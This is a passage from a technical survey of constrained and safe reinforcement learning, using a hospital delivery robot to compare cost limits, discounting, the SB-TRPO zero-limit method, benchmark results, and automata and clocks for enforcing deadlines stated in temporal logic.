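Without discounting, the frequent short entries and the rare long ones have the same expected cost, even though their relative danger depends on the hazard. Frequent entries are probably worse around an MRI scanner, since the magnet can pull a steel object the moment the robot comes in. Long stays would be worse around a heat source.

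In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) criticize expected cost for treating rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the expected maximum number of consecutive steps with a cost. Within a single run, this distinguishes ten scattered seconds in the room from one ten-second stay. But averaged over all runs, it is 0.1 for both the frequent and the rare policy, so it doesn't solve the problem of averaging across runs.

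The average is also taken over different starting points. Suppose 10% of deliveries begin in a ward beside the MRI room, and the robot enters the room in half of those and in none of the others. It enters the room in 5% of all deliveries, so it meets a 5% limit despite the much higher rate from that ward. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single limit with one for each starting state, and trains a neural network to output a multiplier λ(s) for each.

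Some starting states have no safe policy, as when a car is already too close to an obstacle to stop. The cost there stays above the limit whatever the agent learns, so the multiplier grows without bound. Ma and colleagues treat a very large multiplier as a sign that a state has no safe policy. The delivery robot is in such a state if an alarm sounds when it is 9 seconds from the nearest permitted exit.

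They also state a theorem that the separate limits allow at least as much reward as the single limit. This is hard to reconcile with another of their theorems, under which the separate limits permit only a subset of the policies the single limit permits, whenever every starting state can be made safe. The best policy in a subset cannot earn more than the best policy in the full set, so the higher rewards in their experiments are more likely to come from better learning. Each separate limit is still an average over the runs from one starting state, so a policy can meet it despite a few bad runs.

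An expected cost can nevertheless limit the share of bad runs. Let N be the number of seconds a run spends in the room. Every run that enters has N of at least 1, so without discounting

P(the run enters the room) ≤ E[N]

Wachi and colleagues derive the same result by adding up the probabilities of being in the room at each step. Limiting E[N], the expected number of seconds in the room, to 0.001 guarantees that at most one run in 1,000 enters. This limit can be stricter than necessary, because E[N] is the probability of entering multiplied by the average time inside for runs that enter. In the example with rare long stays, the bound is 10%, ten times the true probability. If the cost is 1 for the first entry in each run and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals the probability of entering, but the state must then include whether the robot has already been inside.

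The other reply is to set the cost limit to zero. When costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if the probability of incurring any cost is zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this equivalence to write "never enter, with probability one" as an ordinary CMDP with d = 0. The equivalence would fail if the designer also assigned negative costs to reward careful driving, because these could offset the cost of the robot entering a forbidden region.

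A zero limit is the right requirement but makes learning harder. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that with a limit close to zero, the agent often either stops improving or exceeds the limit anyway. When an episode has thousands of steps, one bad action is enough to break the constraint, and the episode's total does not show which action it was.

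### Discounting and late violations

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an entry that is certain to happen at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to the expected discounted number of visits. Expected visits are therefore guaranteed to be an upper bound on the probability of entry only without discounting.

Discounting also understates small risks that last a long time. Suppose the robot has a 0.1% chance of being in the room each second, independently of where it was before. Its discounted cost is 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.1, however long the run lasts. In a run of 1,000 seconds, it spends one second in the room on average, and it enters at least once in about 63% of such runs.

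Zhang and colleagues apply the limit at every state the agent visits, instead of only at the start. An entry planned for second 500 adds almost nothing to the expected future cost at second 0, but it adds 0.95 at second 495, so the limit rules it out in time. They also show that if the expected future cost stays below εγᵀ, the expected cost at each of the next T steps stays below ε. To keep the chance of being in the room below 0.001 at every step up to the 500th, the limit has to be about 0.0000066. Their experiments use a limit of 0.1 with γ = 0.99, which guarantees only that the chance of a violation 100 steps ahead is below 27%. The 0.1% risk in the example meets a limit of 0.1 at every state, so the long-lasting risk remains.

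For episodes of fixed length, the simplest way to give early and late steps the same weight in the constraint is to discount the reward but not the cost. For tasks that never end, an undiscounted total may be infinite. *ACPO* (2023) adapts the trust-region approach to average cost per step, which also weights all steps equally. Over an endless run, however, any finite number of entries into a forbidden region adds nothing to that average, so an average-cost constraint suits wear and energy use better than a rule that allows no exceptions.

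A zero limit avoids the problem in principle, since any entry into the forbidden region has a discounted cost above zero. But a learner trained on discounted costs receives a signal about 150 times weaker for an entry at step 500 than for one at the start.

### Deadlines and the current state

The cost in a CMDP depends on the current state, the action and the next state, which is enough to penalize entering the MRI room. But if the state contains only the robot's position, a second in the corridor has the same cost whether the robot is late, still on time or not responding to any alarm.

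Limiting the expected number of seconds the robot spends in the corridor during an alarm doesn't ensure that it leaves by the deadline every time. Suppose the hospital sets the limit at 5 seconds per alarm. A robot that leaves after 1 second in nine cases out of ten and after 31 seconds in the tenth averages 4 seconds, so it meets the limit but misses 10% of its deadlines.

The solution is to add memory to the state. Wachi and colleagues describe one form of it, a variable η that holds the remaining cost budget. It starts at ξ, and after each step it becomes

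η ← (η − cₜ) / γ

The total cost of a run never exceeds the limit ξ if and only if no step costs more than the budget left at that moment. This turns a limit on the whole run into a condition the agent can check at every step.

For a single alarm, this budget works as a countdown. Suppose ξ = 5 with no discounting, and each observation of the robot in the corridor uses 1 unit of the budget, from the start of the alarm until the robot first gets clear. If the alarm starts at second 12, the observations at seconds 12 to 16 use up the budget, and one more at second 17 exceeds it, exactly when the deadline passes. A second alarm needs a new countdown, and a rule to stay clear for a minute needs another timer, so general methods track progress with automata and clocks. Once the state contains the countdown, all the formulations in the table also apply to the deadline.

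A requirement to respond eventually, with no deadline, needs no countdown. If the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every second that an alarm is pending, a finite limit on the expected undiscounted total ensures that it answers with probability one, because a run with no answer has infinite cost. Discounting removes this guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a run in which the robot never answers has a discounted cost of 100, so a robot that ignores 5% of alarms and answers the rest at once still meets a limit of 5.

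Wachi and colleagues leave temporal logic out of their survey's comparison of constraint formulations and mention it only as another way to state constraints. A designer who chooses one of these formulations therefore still has to decide what information about the past the state must include.

### Violations before training ends

A CMDP defines which policies are acceptable, but the agent has to try unacceptable policies before it finds an acceptable one. Achiam and colleagues point out that a Lagrangian method ensures that the policy meets the limit only once learning has converged. In the example with the oscillating multiplier, the robot takes the shortcut for the first seven rounds. If each round has 1,000 deliveries, the robot enters the MRI room about 700 times before it first tries the long route.

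CPO aims to meet the cost limit at every update, but an agent can meet a positive limit and still accumulate costs. A common limit in research is an average cost of 25 per episode. At that average, an agent trained for 20 million steps, or 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, would accumulate a total cost of 500,000.

This result is awkward because the field adopted constrained reinforcement learning partly to make learning itself safe. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed it as the standard formalism for safe exploration. The release note for their benchmark, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), described the benchmark as a way to measure progress toward agents that respect constraints "while training".

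According to the survey, methods that guarantee safety during training usually limit the cost of each step instead of the total, and they need some knowledge in advance. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) assumes a known safe way to behave, since otherwise nothing could prevent a violation in the first episode. It also assumes that the agent knows which states each action could lead to, though not how likely each one is. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) instead allows an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state, and requires a reliable estimate of how uncertain the predicted cost is. A hospital could provide the emergency stop more easily than the list of possible next states. Another option is to learn from recorded data, which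 poses no risk until someone deploys the policy.

### What the common benchmarks test

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended OpenAI's Safety Gym into what is now a standard set of simulated tasks. Robots move to a series of goals, push boxes, press highlighted buttons or run as fast as possible. They incur costs for entering hazard zones, touching pillars or fragile vases, crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. Two tasks with robotic hands also limit finger joint angles.

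Nearly all of these constraints have the form "always stay out of certain states", such as G ¬hazard or G (speed ≤ limit). None of the constraints Ji and colleagues list sets a deadline for responding to an event, requires the robot to stay clear for some time afterwards, or fixes the order of two events. The goal and button tasks require a kind of response, because a new target appears after each success, but a slow robot earns less reward rather than violating a constraint. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks do not cover every form of constraint.

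The six tasks used by Zhang and colleagues also have no cost for missing a response deadline. Their costs cover an ant's speed, a cart pole's angular velocity, a drone's permitted flight area, hazard zones, robot arm collisions, and a car hitting another vehicle or leaving the road. A method can rank first on both benchmarks without any evidence that it can meet a 5-second deadline.

The usual limit makes even the "always" requirements much weaker. Ji and colleagues set it to an average cost of 25 per episode, so if each step in a hazard zone costs 1, a robot can spend 25 steps there in every episode and still comply. In their results, CPO exceeded this limit on 12 of 20 navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable multiplier to the widely used policy-updating algorithm PPO, exceeded it on 6. Both did better on the speed-limit tasks, where PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98%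 and reward by 45% compared with plain PPO.

### SB-TRPO and the zero limit

Wagner and colleagues, who first posted SB-TRPO in December 2025, argue that using a positive limit such as 25 confuses the requirement with an algorithm setting. A limit is reasonable for battery use but not for collisions in a hospital, where no number is acceptable. No single limit can suit every task either, because the amount of violation an agent needs to make progress varies greatly. They found that it was about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on one pushing task, and well below 1 on the velocity and circle tasks.

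The standard methods work poorly when the cost limit is zero. The cost can never fall below the limit, so a Lagrange multiplier can only rise, and the result depends heavily on its initial value. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) spends much of its time in recovery steps that ignore the reward.

Suppose every delivery passes a junction where one turn leads to the ward and the other into the MRI room. Early in training, the robot reaches the junction in half of its runs and takes the wrong turn in a fifth of those, so it enters the MRI room in 10% of runs. It can lower the cost by learning the correct turn or by staying away from the junction. A recovery step does not favor the first option, and a robot that avoids the junction delivers nothing. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in a small MDP of this kind, CPO with a cost limit of zero never increases the probability of approaching the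 junction, although a policy with no cost and full reward exists.

SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimization) asks for less at each update. If c* is the lowest cost the agent could reach within the trust region, the next policy must satisfy

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ J_C(πₖ) − β(J_C(πₖ) − c*)

and among the policies that do, the method picks the one with the highest reward. The experiments use a safety bias β of 0.75. If the current cost is 0.10 and the lowest cost within reach is 0.06, the cost must fall by at least 0.03, and the agent can use the remaining freedom to earn reward. Setting β to 1 gives CPO. The practical version calculates one step that favors only reward and another that favors only cost, then blends them with just enough of the cost step to meet the condition.

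Wagner and colleagues prove that, for finite MDPs with exact updates, the cost converges to its lowest possible value and, when β is below 1, the reward converges to the best available at that cost. The theorem covers only the limit, so it does not guarantee zero cost after any particular number of updates.

The SB-TRPO paper compares its method with ten others on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using a limit of zero for all ten, 20 million training steps and five random seeds. The table gives two of the paper's measures for four methods. Safe reward is the average return, counting every episode with a violation as 0, and the percentage is the share of episodes without a violation. TRPO is an older trust-region algorithm without constraints, and TRPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier.

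| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 / 99% | 0.96 / 99% | 11 / 81% | 7.5 / 86% |
| Point Push | 0.33 / 79% | −1.2 / 77% | −0.49 / 78% | −0.29 / 59% |
| Car Push | 0.38 / 71% | −1.3 / 93% | −0.19 / 89% | −0.13 / 65% |
| Point Goal | 1.6 / 68% | −1.3 / 86% | 0.09 / 79% | 1.3 / 47% |
| Car Goal | 1.4 / 66% | −0.73 / 82% | 0.23 / 75% | 1.2 / 45% |
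| Hopper Velocity | 860 / 100% | 880 / 100% | 72 / 60% | 510 / 58% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48 / 98% | −3.8 / 99% | 1.3 / 33% | 18 / 57% |

SB-TRPO is the only one of the four methods with a positive safe reward on every task. CPO's safe reward is negative on five of the seven tasks, which in the goal tasks means that the robot tends to move away from its target. But CPO violates the constraint less often than SB-TRPO on both goal tasks and on Car Push, and equally often on Hopper Velocity. Wagner and colleagues say their method has the highest safe reward among methods that are safe in at least half of all episodes, or is the safest among those with positive safe reward. A hospital would require far more than half of episodes to be safe. Safe reward is also flawed when returns are negative, because an unsafe episode counts as 0 and raises the average.

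They also retrained four of the other methods with a limit of 15, and concluded that the looser limit made these methods much less safe on easier tasks without substantially improving rewards. Safety clearly fell. On Swimmer Velocity, for example, CPO's share of episodes without a violation dropped from 99% to 0.1%. The claim about rewards does not hold for CPO on Car Circle, where the safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 while the share of safe episodes fell from 99% to 54%. On Point Goal with the limit of 15, C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, reached a safe reward of 1.2 with 66% of episodes safe, close to SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 68%. Some of SB-TRPO's lead therefore comes from how badly the other methods handle a limit of zero.

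SB-TRPO has no cost limit to tune, but it does have a parameter, β. As β increased from 0.6 to 0.9, the trained policies became safer but earned less reward, and the trade-off was nearly linear. In theory, any β below 1 eventually leads to the same result, but after 20 million steps β still sets a trade-off between reward and safety, much as a cost limit would.

None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. SB-TRPO broke the constraint in about a third of episodes on both goal tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals, since a robot that narrowly misses a hazard gets no warning, and partly to noisy estimates from limited data. They assume training happens in a simulator and recommend adding separate safeguards when the policy goes into use.

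## Tracking deadlines with automata and clocks

The cost budget in the previous section counted down the seconds after a single alarm, and an automaton can do the same for any number of alarms. An automaton is a finite machine that reads a trace one observation at a time and changes state by fixed rules, so its current state summarizes the part of the past that still matters.

### An automaton for the alarm rule

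For a robot that decides once a second, the rule G (alarm → F[0,5] clear) needs seven states. In *idle*, no alarm is pending. Five waiting states, from *5 left* to *1 left*, track the seconds remaining for the robot to leave the corridor. In *violated*, the deadline has passed.

| Current state | Robot is clear | Robot in corridor, no new alarm | Robot in corridor, new alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | idle | 5 left |
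| 5 left | idle | 4 left | 4 left |
| 4 left | idle | 3 left | 3 left |
| 3 left | idle | 2 left | 2 left |
| 2 left | idle | 1 left | 1 left |
| 1 left | idle | violated | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

If an alarm starts at second 12 and the robot stays in the corridor, the automaton moves to *5 left* at once, reaches *1 left* at second 16 and enters *violated* at second 17.

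The last two columns differ only in the *idle* row. A response that meets the oldest pending alarm's deadline also meets the deadlines of later alarms, and missing that first deadline already breaks the rule, so the automaton tracks only the oldest alarm.

This shortcut works only for deciding whether a run obeys the rule. If alarms start at seconds 12 and 15 and the robot leaves at second 19, it is late for the first and on time for the second. A hospital that wants to count late responses needs a timer for each pending alarm.

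### When one timer is not enough

The stricter rule "leave within 5 seconds and then stay out for a minute", or G (alarm → F[0,5] G[0,60] clear), needs more than one timer. Suppose an alarm starts at second 0 and the robot is clear from second 4, so it must stay out through second 64. If a new alarm starts at second 62, the automaton must track both the 2 seconds left in the current minute out and the 5 seconds within which the next one must begin. Tracking only the new deadline could let the robot return too early, at second 63, while tracking only the current minute could let it return at second 65 and still be there after second 67. Timers also multiply the number of states, since one with 6 values and one with 61 have 366 combinations.

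For some short formulas, no fixed number of timers is enough. Maler, Nickovic and Pnueli (2005) prove this in *Real Time Temporal Logic* for rules such as "whenever the alarm is on, a chime must sound between 5 and 6 seconds later". Suppose two on-off patterns of the alarm over 5 seconds differ at some moment t, with the alarm on in the first and off in the second. If the chime sounds continuously except from 5 to just over 6 seconds after t, the rule is broken for the first pattern but not for the second, so the automaton has to remember exactly which pattern occurred. In continuous time, the alarm can switch on and off any number of times in 5 seconds, and each switch needs its own timer.

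Discrete steps make the number of patterns finite, but it can be huge. The automaton must distinguish 32 patterns with one-second steps and about 10¹⁵ with 0.1-second steps. Maler and colleagues suggest counting the alarm only after it has stayed on for a minimum time, here one second, which limits how many separate obligations can be open. The robot's deadline does not have this problem because its interval starts at 0, so no response can come too early to count.

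### The product MDP

The robot can use the automaton only if it sees the automaton's state. A product MDP provides this by pairing each state s of the original MDP with each state q of the automaton. If δ is the automaton's transition table and L(s′) lists the propositions that are true in s′, the transition probabilities are

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

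The automaton adds no randomness, since each observation leads to exactly one next state.

*Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) illustrates why the pair is necessary with an agent that must visit A and then B. From the same square, the agent should head for A if it has not been there yet and for B if it has. Likewise, at the same spot in the corridor, the delivery robot should continue its round if the automaton is in *idle* but head for the exit if it is in *2 left*. Learning methods such as Automaton Constrained Q-Learning therefore give the agent the automaton's state along with its own.

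In the product, both of the robot's rules forbid certain states. Call a pair (s, q) *bad* if s is in the MRI room or q is *violated*. The two rules together become

G ¬bad

so any method for staying out of a forbidden region can also handle the deadline. For example, the cost for a run's first entry into the MRI room can become a cost for its first bad state. A hospital that wants a different limit for each rule can keep two separate costs.

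The automaton never leaves the *violated* state, so a robot that has missed one deadline loses nothing more by ignoring every later alarm in the same run. Ending the episode at the first violation removes this problem in training, but a deployed robot still has to leave the corridor even when it is late. The designer can instead record the violation, keep requiring the robot to leave, and return the automaton to *idle* once it has left.

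The product also contains states in which a violation has not happened yet but is certain. For example, in *2 left*, a robot that is 3 seconds from the nearest permitted exit will be late whatever it does. A robot at the far end of the corridor will be late in all five waiting states.

Some tasks also have to be finished before the episode ends. For these, Aksaray and colleagues add the current time to the product, because an agent that has not yet visited A can explore early in an episode but must head there near the end. For the delivery robot, this would multiply 700 states by 61 in a 60-second episode. The alarm rule doesn't need the current time in the product if the episode continues until the last deadline has passed.

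### Growth of the state space

An alternative to an automaton is to store the recent past. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) does this with a τ-MDP, whose state is the sequence of the last τ states of the original MDP. For a 5-second deadline, τ is 6 with one-second steps and 51 with 0.1-second steps, because the sequence includes both ends of the interval.

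Suppose the hospital map has 100 cells, and the robot can stay put or move to one of four neighbors at each step. The automaton needs one waiting state per step, plus *idle* and *violated*.

| Time step | Cells × automaton states | All sequences of cells | Sequences the robot could drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 100 × 7 = 700 | 100⁶ = 10¹² | at most 312,500 |
| 0.1 s | 100 × 52 = 5,200 | 100⁵¹ = 10¹⁰² | at most about 9 × 10³⁶ |

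The sequences in the table exclude alarms, which would increase the number of sequences. With a time step ten times shorter, the product grows about sevenfold, while the stored history becomes far too large for any computer. The product may grow more in practice, because a robot that moves only a tenth as far per step may need a finer map. With map cells a tenth as wide, the product would have 520,000 states.

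Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, measured the difference on a 36-cell grid. The agent had to visit each of two regions within every window of h steps. Their method keeps one counter per region, which resets to its maximum at each visit and otherwise falls by one per step. The table compares this method with the τ-MDP over 10,000 training episodes.

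| Window h | States with counters | Possible histories | Training with counters | Training with histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 324 | 46,656 | 6 min | 21 min |
| 4 steps | 900 | about 60 million | 18 min | 290 min |
| 5 steps | 1,296 | about 2.2 billion | 24 min | out of memory |

The τ-MDP ran out of memory even though Venkataraman and colleagues had left out histories with impossible moves. The counters made learning faster, but the policies trained with them satisfied the rule in only 68%, 82% and 84% of test runs for the three windows. Tight windows are hard to meet when the agent's movements are uncertain, even if the agent remembers the deadline.

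Measuring margins in time requires even longer histories. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stores δ additional steps so that the agent can measure how far a run could shift in time before whether it satisfies the specification changes. For the robot, a one-second margin in steps of 0.1 seconds would multiply the number of cell sequences by 100¹⁰.

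### Clocks that measure seconds

The seven-state automaton counts decisions, so it measures seconds correctly only if every decision takes exactly one second. Alur and Dill's *Automata For Modeling Real-Time Systems* introduced timed automata, which measure time directly. A timed automaton has a finite set of clocks that all run at the same rate. A transition can reset a clock to zero, and it can have a guard, a condition on the clock readings that must hold for the transition to happen.

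With a clock x, the alarm rule needs only three states:

- From *idle*, an alarm while the robot is in the corridor resets x to 0 and leads to *waiting*.
- From *waiting*, a clear observation with x ≤ 5 leads back to *idle*.
- From *waiting*, any observation with x > 5 leads to *violated*.

A new alarm in *waiting* must not reset x, or frequent alarms could postpone the deadline forever. The three states and the guards do not depend on how often the robot makes decisions, but the product MDP must now include the clock reading.

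An integer clock counts whole time units. For this rule, it needs only the readings 0 to 5 and "more than 5", because all later readings have the same effect on the guards. A continuous clock can show any value, such as 3.72 seconds. A neural network can take that value as an input, but a learner that stores its estimates in a table must sort the readings into finitely many groups.

Continuous clocks matter most when actions take varying amounts of time. A semi-Markov decision process (semi-MDP) models this by replacing P(s′ | s, a) with P(s′, τ | s, a), where τ is the time until the next observation. Suppose the clock shows 2.5 seconds left and the robot can leave by either of two doors. One takes 2 seconds to pass. The other takes 1 or 3 seconds with equal probability, so the robot would be late half the time. An automaton that counts decisions would treat the two doors as equally safe,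 because passing either one is a single decision.

Continuous time can also make the memory grow without limit. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) start another copy of the clock for each new obligation. They believe this growth is hard to avoid in general, because with real-valued times there is no limit to how many different clock readings matter. In their practical version, they keep a fixed number of copies and treat any further obligation as failed. If the rule is known to be a simple deadline, a designer can avoid the problem by keeping only the oldest clock.

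A clock also has to start at the right event. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, use a timed automaton with a single global clock that starts with the run. In their first task, an agent has to visit one cell between steps 5 and 10 and another between steps 15 and 20. The clock suits a fixed schedule like this, but not a deadline that starts when an alarm sounds at an unpredictable time, and they name the single clock as a limitation. Their formal product pairs the agent's state only with the automaton's state, although they write that the clock reading belongs there too. Without it, an agent that has not yet made its first visit could not distinguish step 3, when it is too early, from step 9, when it has to hurry.

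### Timed reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that gives rewards based on the history it has read. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks, guards and resets to create timed reward machines, which can give a reward for a transition or a penalty for each unit of time spent in a state. At each decision, the agent now chooses a pair (d, a), which means "wait for d time units, then do a". The action takes one unit, so every clock advances by d + 1. Rewards are discounted by elapsed time, so a long wait makes later rewards worth less.

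The introductory example is a simulated taxi that should drive slowly because of heavy traffic. One clock, x, measures the time spent on each move, and the taxi earns more if it waits long enough for x to exceed 1. Another clock, y, sets a deadline by allowing the pick-up only while y ≤ 14. The taxi must then take the passenger to the destination, still driving slowly. Each wait earns reward but uses up time before the deadline. With an ordinary reward machine, which has no delay actions, the taxi cannot choose to wait, and it earned less than with the timed versions.

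Roy and colleagues study both integer and continuous clocks. In a small example with γ = 0.9, the agent does well only if its first wait lies strictly between 0 and 1 time unit. With integer clocks it must wait 0 or 1, and its return is −3.7 or −4.1. With continuous clocks, a wait of 0.1 gives about 11.1. The return rises toward 11.3 as the wait approaches 0, but a wait of exactly 0 violates the guard. No best policy exists, so a learner can only find a policy whose return is arbitrarily close to the limit.

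To learn with continuous clocks, they group clock readings into regions, so that all readings in a region satisfy the same guards. A single clock with a largest constant of 5 has 12 regions: the exact readings 0 to 5, the five gaps between them, and everything above 5. The agent chooses among delays that bring the clocks very close to the edge of a region, such as just after 4 or just before 5. They prove that this gives nearly optimal policies for runs of bounded length when the discount factor is close enough to 1.

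The experiments used the taxi and Frozen Lake, a grid of 64 cells in which the agent must reach three goals in order without falling into a hole. The sizes below are numbers of states.

| Task | Original MDP | Product, integer clocks | Explored | Product, continuous clocks | Explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, first version | 500 | 51,000 | 1,050 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Taxi, second version | 500 | 127,500 | 910 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |
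| Frozen Lake, first version | 64 | 13,056 | 1,693 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 |
| Frozen Lake, second version | 64 | 768 | 174 | 2,880 | 247 |

Continuous clocks made the product up to about 180 times larger, but learning took at most about twice as long, and never more than six minutes. Most product states are unreachable, so the learner never visits them. Continuous clocks often led to higher returns in tasks that required substantial waiting. Returns also rose, and episodes became shorter, when the learner used each real step to work out what would have happened with other delays and clock readings.

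These results apply only partly to the delivery robot. The taxi chooses how long to wait, and its surroundings do not change in the meantime, so the model cannot represent an alarm that starts during a 4-second wait. The learned policies also tend to act as close to a time limit as the guards allow. This is sensible when time is measured exactly, but a robot that plans to leave the corridor at 4.99 seconds will be late after even a slight delay. A designer can allow for such delays by writing a stricter guard, such as x ≤ 4, without changing the method.

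### What happens between observations

A robot that moves at 2 meters per second and observes its position every 0.1 seconds travels up to 0.2 meters between observations. It could go 0.1 meters into the MRI room and be out again by the next observation, and the automaton would not register the entry. If the robot observed its position only once per second, it could go 1 meter inside undetected.

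Ničković (2008), in *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties*, shows the same problem for measured signals, where a small shift in the sampling times can hide the moment a signal crosses zero. Interpolating between samples helps when they lie on opposite sides of the threshold, but not when the robot enters and leaves the forbidden region between observations, because both samples are then on the safe side.

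A margin solves this, as a large enough robustness value did. At this speed and time step, the condition for the room becomes d ≥ 0.1 instead of d ≥ 0.

That margin is enough for checking a finished run, but a robot that is heading for the door needs more room to stop. Suppose it needs 0.1 seconds to compute a decision and brakes at 1 meter per second squared. Up to 0.2 seconds can pass between a change in its position and the start of braking, so at speed v it has to keep a distance of at least

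0.2v + v²/2

which is 2.4 meters at 2 meters per second and 0.7 meters at half that speed. The state must therefore include the robot's speed, since the same position can be safe for a slow robot and too late for a fast one.

Sampling affects the deadline too. If an alarm starts just after an observation, the automaton starts the countdown almost a full step late. With one-second steps, a robot could use all five waiting states and leave nearly 6 seconds after the alarm. Removing one waiting state fixes this, leaving four with one-second steps and 49 with 0.1-second steps. The shorter step is better here because the correction shortens the robot's time to leave by only 0.1 seconds instead of a full second. A very short alarm signal could also start and stop between two observations, so the alarm system should hold the signal until the robot has read it.

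### How the 5 seconds are spent

A robot with a top speed of 2 meters per second can reach an exit 10 meters away within 5 seconds only if it is already driving toward that exit at full speed. A robot driving away from the exit must start closer. If the alarm signal takes 0.3 seconds to reach it, it keeps moving away for that time, then has to brake to a stop and accelerate back at the same rate.

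| Stage | Time used | Total time | Distance past its position when the alarm started |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm signal reaches the robot | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 m |
| The robot waits for its next observation | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 0.8 m |
| It computes a decision | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 m |
| It brakes to a standstill | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 m |
| It accelerates back toward the exit | 2.0 s | 4.5 s | 1.0 m |
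| It drives at 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 5.0 s | 0 m |

After 5 seconds, the robot is back where it was when the alarm started, so it meets the deadline only if it was already at the exit. If it made decisions once per second, it would do worse, because waiting up to a second for the next observation would leave it about 3.5 meters short of that position.

Driving more slowly before the alarm helps more than faster electronics would. If the robot drives through the corridor at 1 meter per second but may speed up to 2 after an alarm, it travels only 1 more meter before turning back. It can then cover 5 meters in the remaining 3.5 seconds, so it can be up to 4 meters from the exit when the alarm sounds. Eliminating the 0.5-second reaction time at the original speed would gain only 2 meters.

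Any delay before the automaton reads the alarm must be subtracted from the countdown, because the automaton cannot measure it. Here that delay is up to 0.4 seconds, which leaves 46 waiting states of 0.1 seconds instead of 50. Computation and braking happen during the countdown, so the agent can learn to allow for them, but only if the simulator reproduces them. If the simulated robot turns around instantly, the agent will learn to start for the exit too late.

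### Delayed and uncertain observations

Observations of the robot's position can also arrive late, for example when they come from ceiling cameras over a network. If the alarm and the position always arrive with the same delay, the automaton still reaches the right verdict, only later. If the delays differ, the verdict can be wrong. Suppose the alarm takes 0.5 seconds to arrive and the position 0.1 seconds. A robot that gets clear 5.4 seconds after the alarm then appears to have taken exactly 5 seconds.

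Time stamps correct this. If an alarm stamped 12.0 arrives at 12.3, an automaton with steps of 0.1 seconds should start with 47 steps left instead of 50. The automaton should also wait for a position stamped after the deadline before recording a violation, because the message that the robot is clear may still be on its way. The robot can't wait for that message, so it should act as if it were still in the corridor until the message arrives.

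With a delay, the latest observation also no longer determines where the robot is now. The robot may have taken several actions since then, and the product has to include them to remain an MDP. With a three-step delay and five possible actions, there are 125 possible action sequences, which would increase the number of product states from 5,200 to 650,000.

Position readings can be wrong as well as late. In another test by Wang and colleagues, an agent on a grid of 100 cells saw its true position only 90% of the time and had to visit two cells within set time windows. It succeeded in about 90% of trials, although the paper states that the product makes every run satisfy the timing rules "by construction". The automaton detects a missed window, but it cannot prevent one when movements and observations are uncertain.

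The test also gives the agent the automaton's true state, even when the agent's position is uncertain. A hospital robot would have to infer that state from its unreliable position readings. If they wrongly place it outside the corridor, its automaton returns to *idle* and the countdown stops while the robot is still in the way. The robot should therefore count as clear only when it is past the corridor by more than the largest likely position error. With an error of up to 0.3 meters, the condition c ≥ 0 becomes c ≥ 0.3, and the robot needs slightly more of its 5 seconds to meet it.

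## Training policies to satisfy a formula

A product MDP lets the agent see how much time it has left, but learning also needs a number that separates good runs from bad ones. To derive that number from a formula, designers can reward the agent when the automaton accepts the run, use the run's STL robustness as the reward, or keep the ordinary task reward and penalize each violation.

### Paying for acceptance

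Some states of an automaton are accepting. For a task such as "collect the supplies, then deliver them", the automaton reaches an accepting state when the delivery is complete, and the simplest reward is 1 at that moment and 0 otherwise. Requirements that never end need a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it keeps returning to accepting states forever. For this case, Bozkurt and colleagues use an existing scheme in which the agent earns r in each accepting state and nothing elsewhere. The discount factor is 1 − r in accepting states and 1 − r² in all others. A run that stays in accepting states throughout earns

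r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + … = 1

A run that never reaches an accepting state earns 0, so for small r the expected return is close to the probability that the automaton accepts. For larger r the approximation is rough. With r = 0.1, a run that takes 100 steps to reach the accepting states and then stays there earns only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

This signal is sparse because the agent earns nothing until it has succeeded. Suppose an alarm sounds and a robot has five steps to reach the nearest exit, which is five cells straight ahead. At each step, the untrained robot picks at random between staying put and moving in one of four directions. Only one of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of five actions gets it out in time. If the robot earns reward only for meeting the deadline, the other 3,124 sequences all earn the same reward, including those that end one cell from the exit. In a task with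 two such stages, the robot would succeed by chance about once in 10 million attempts.

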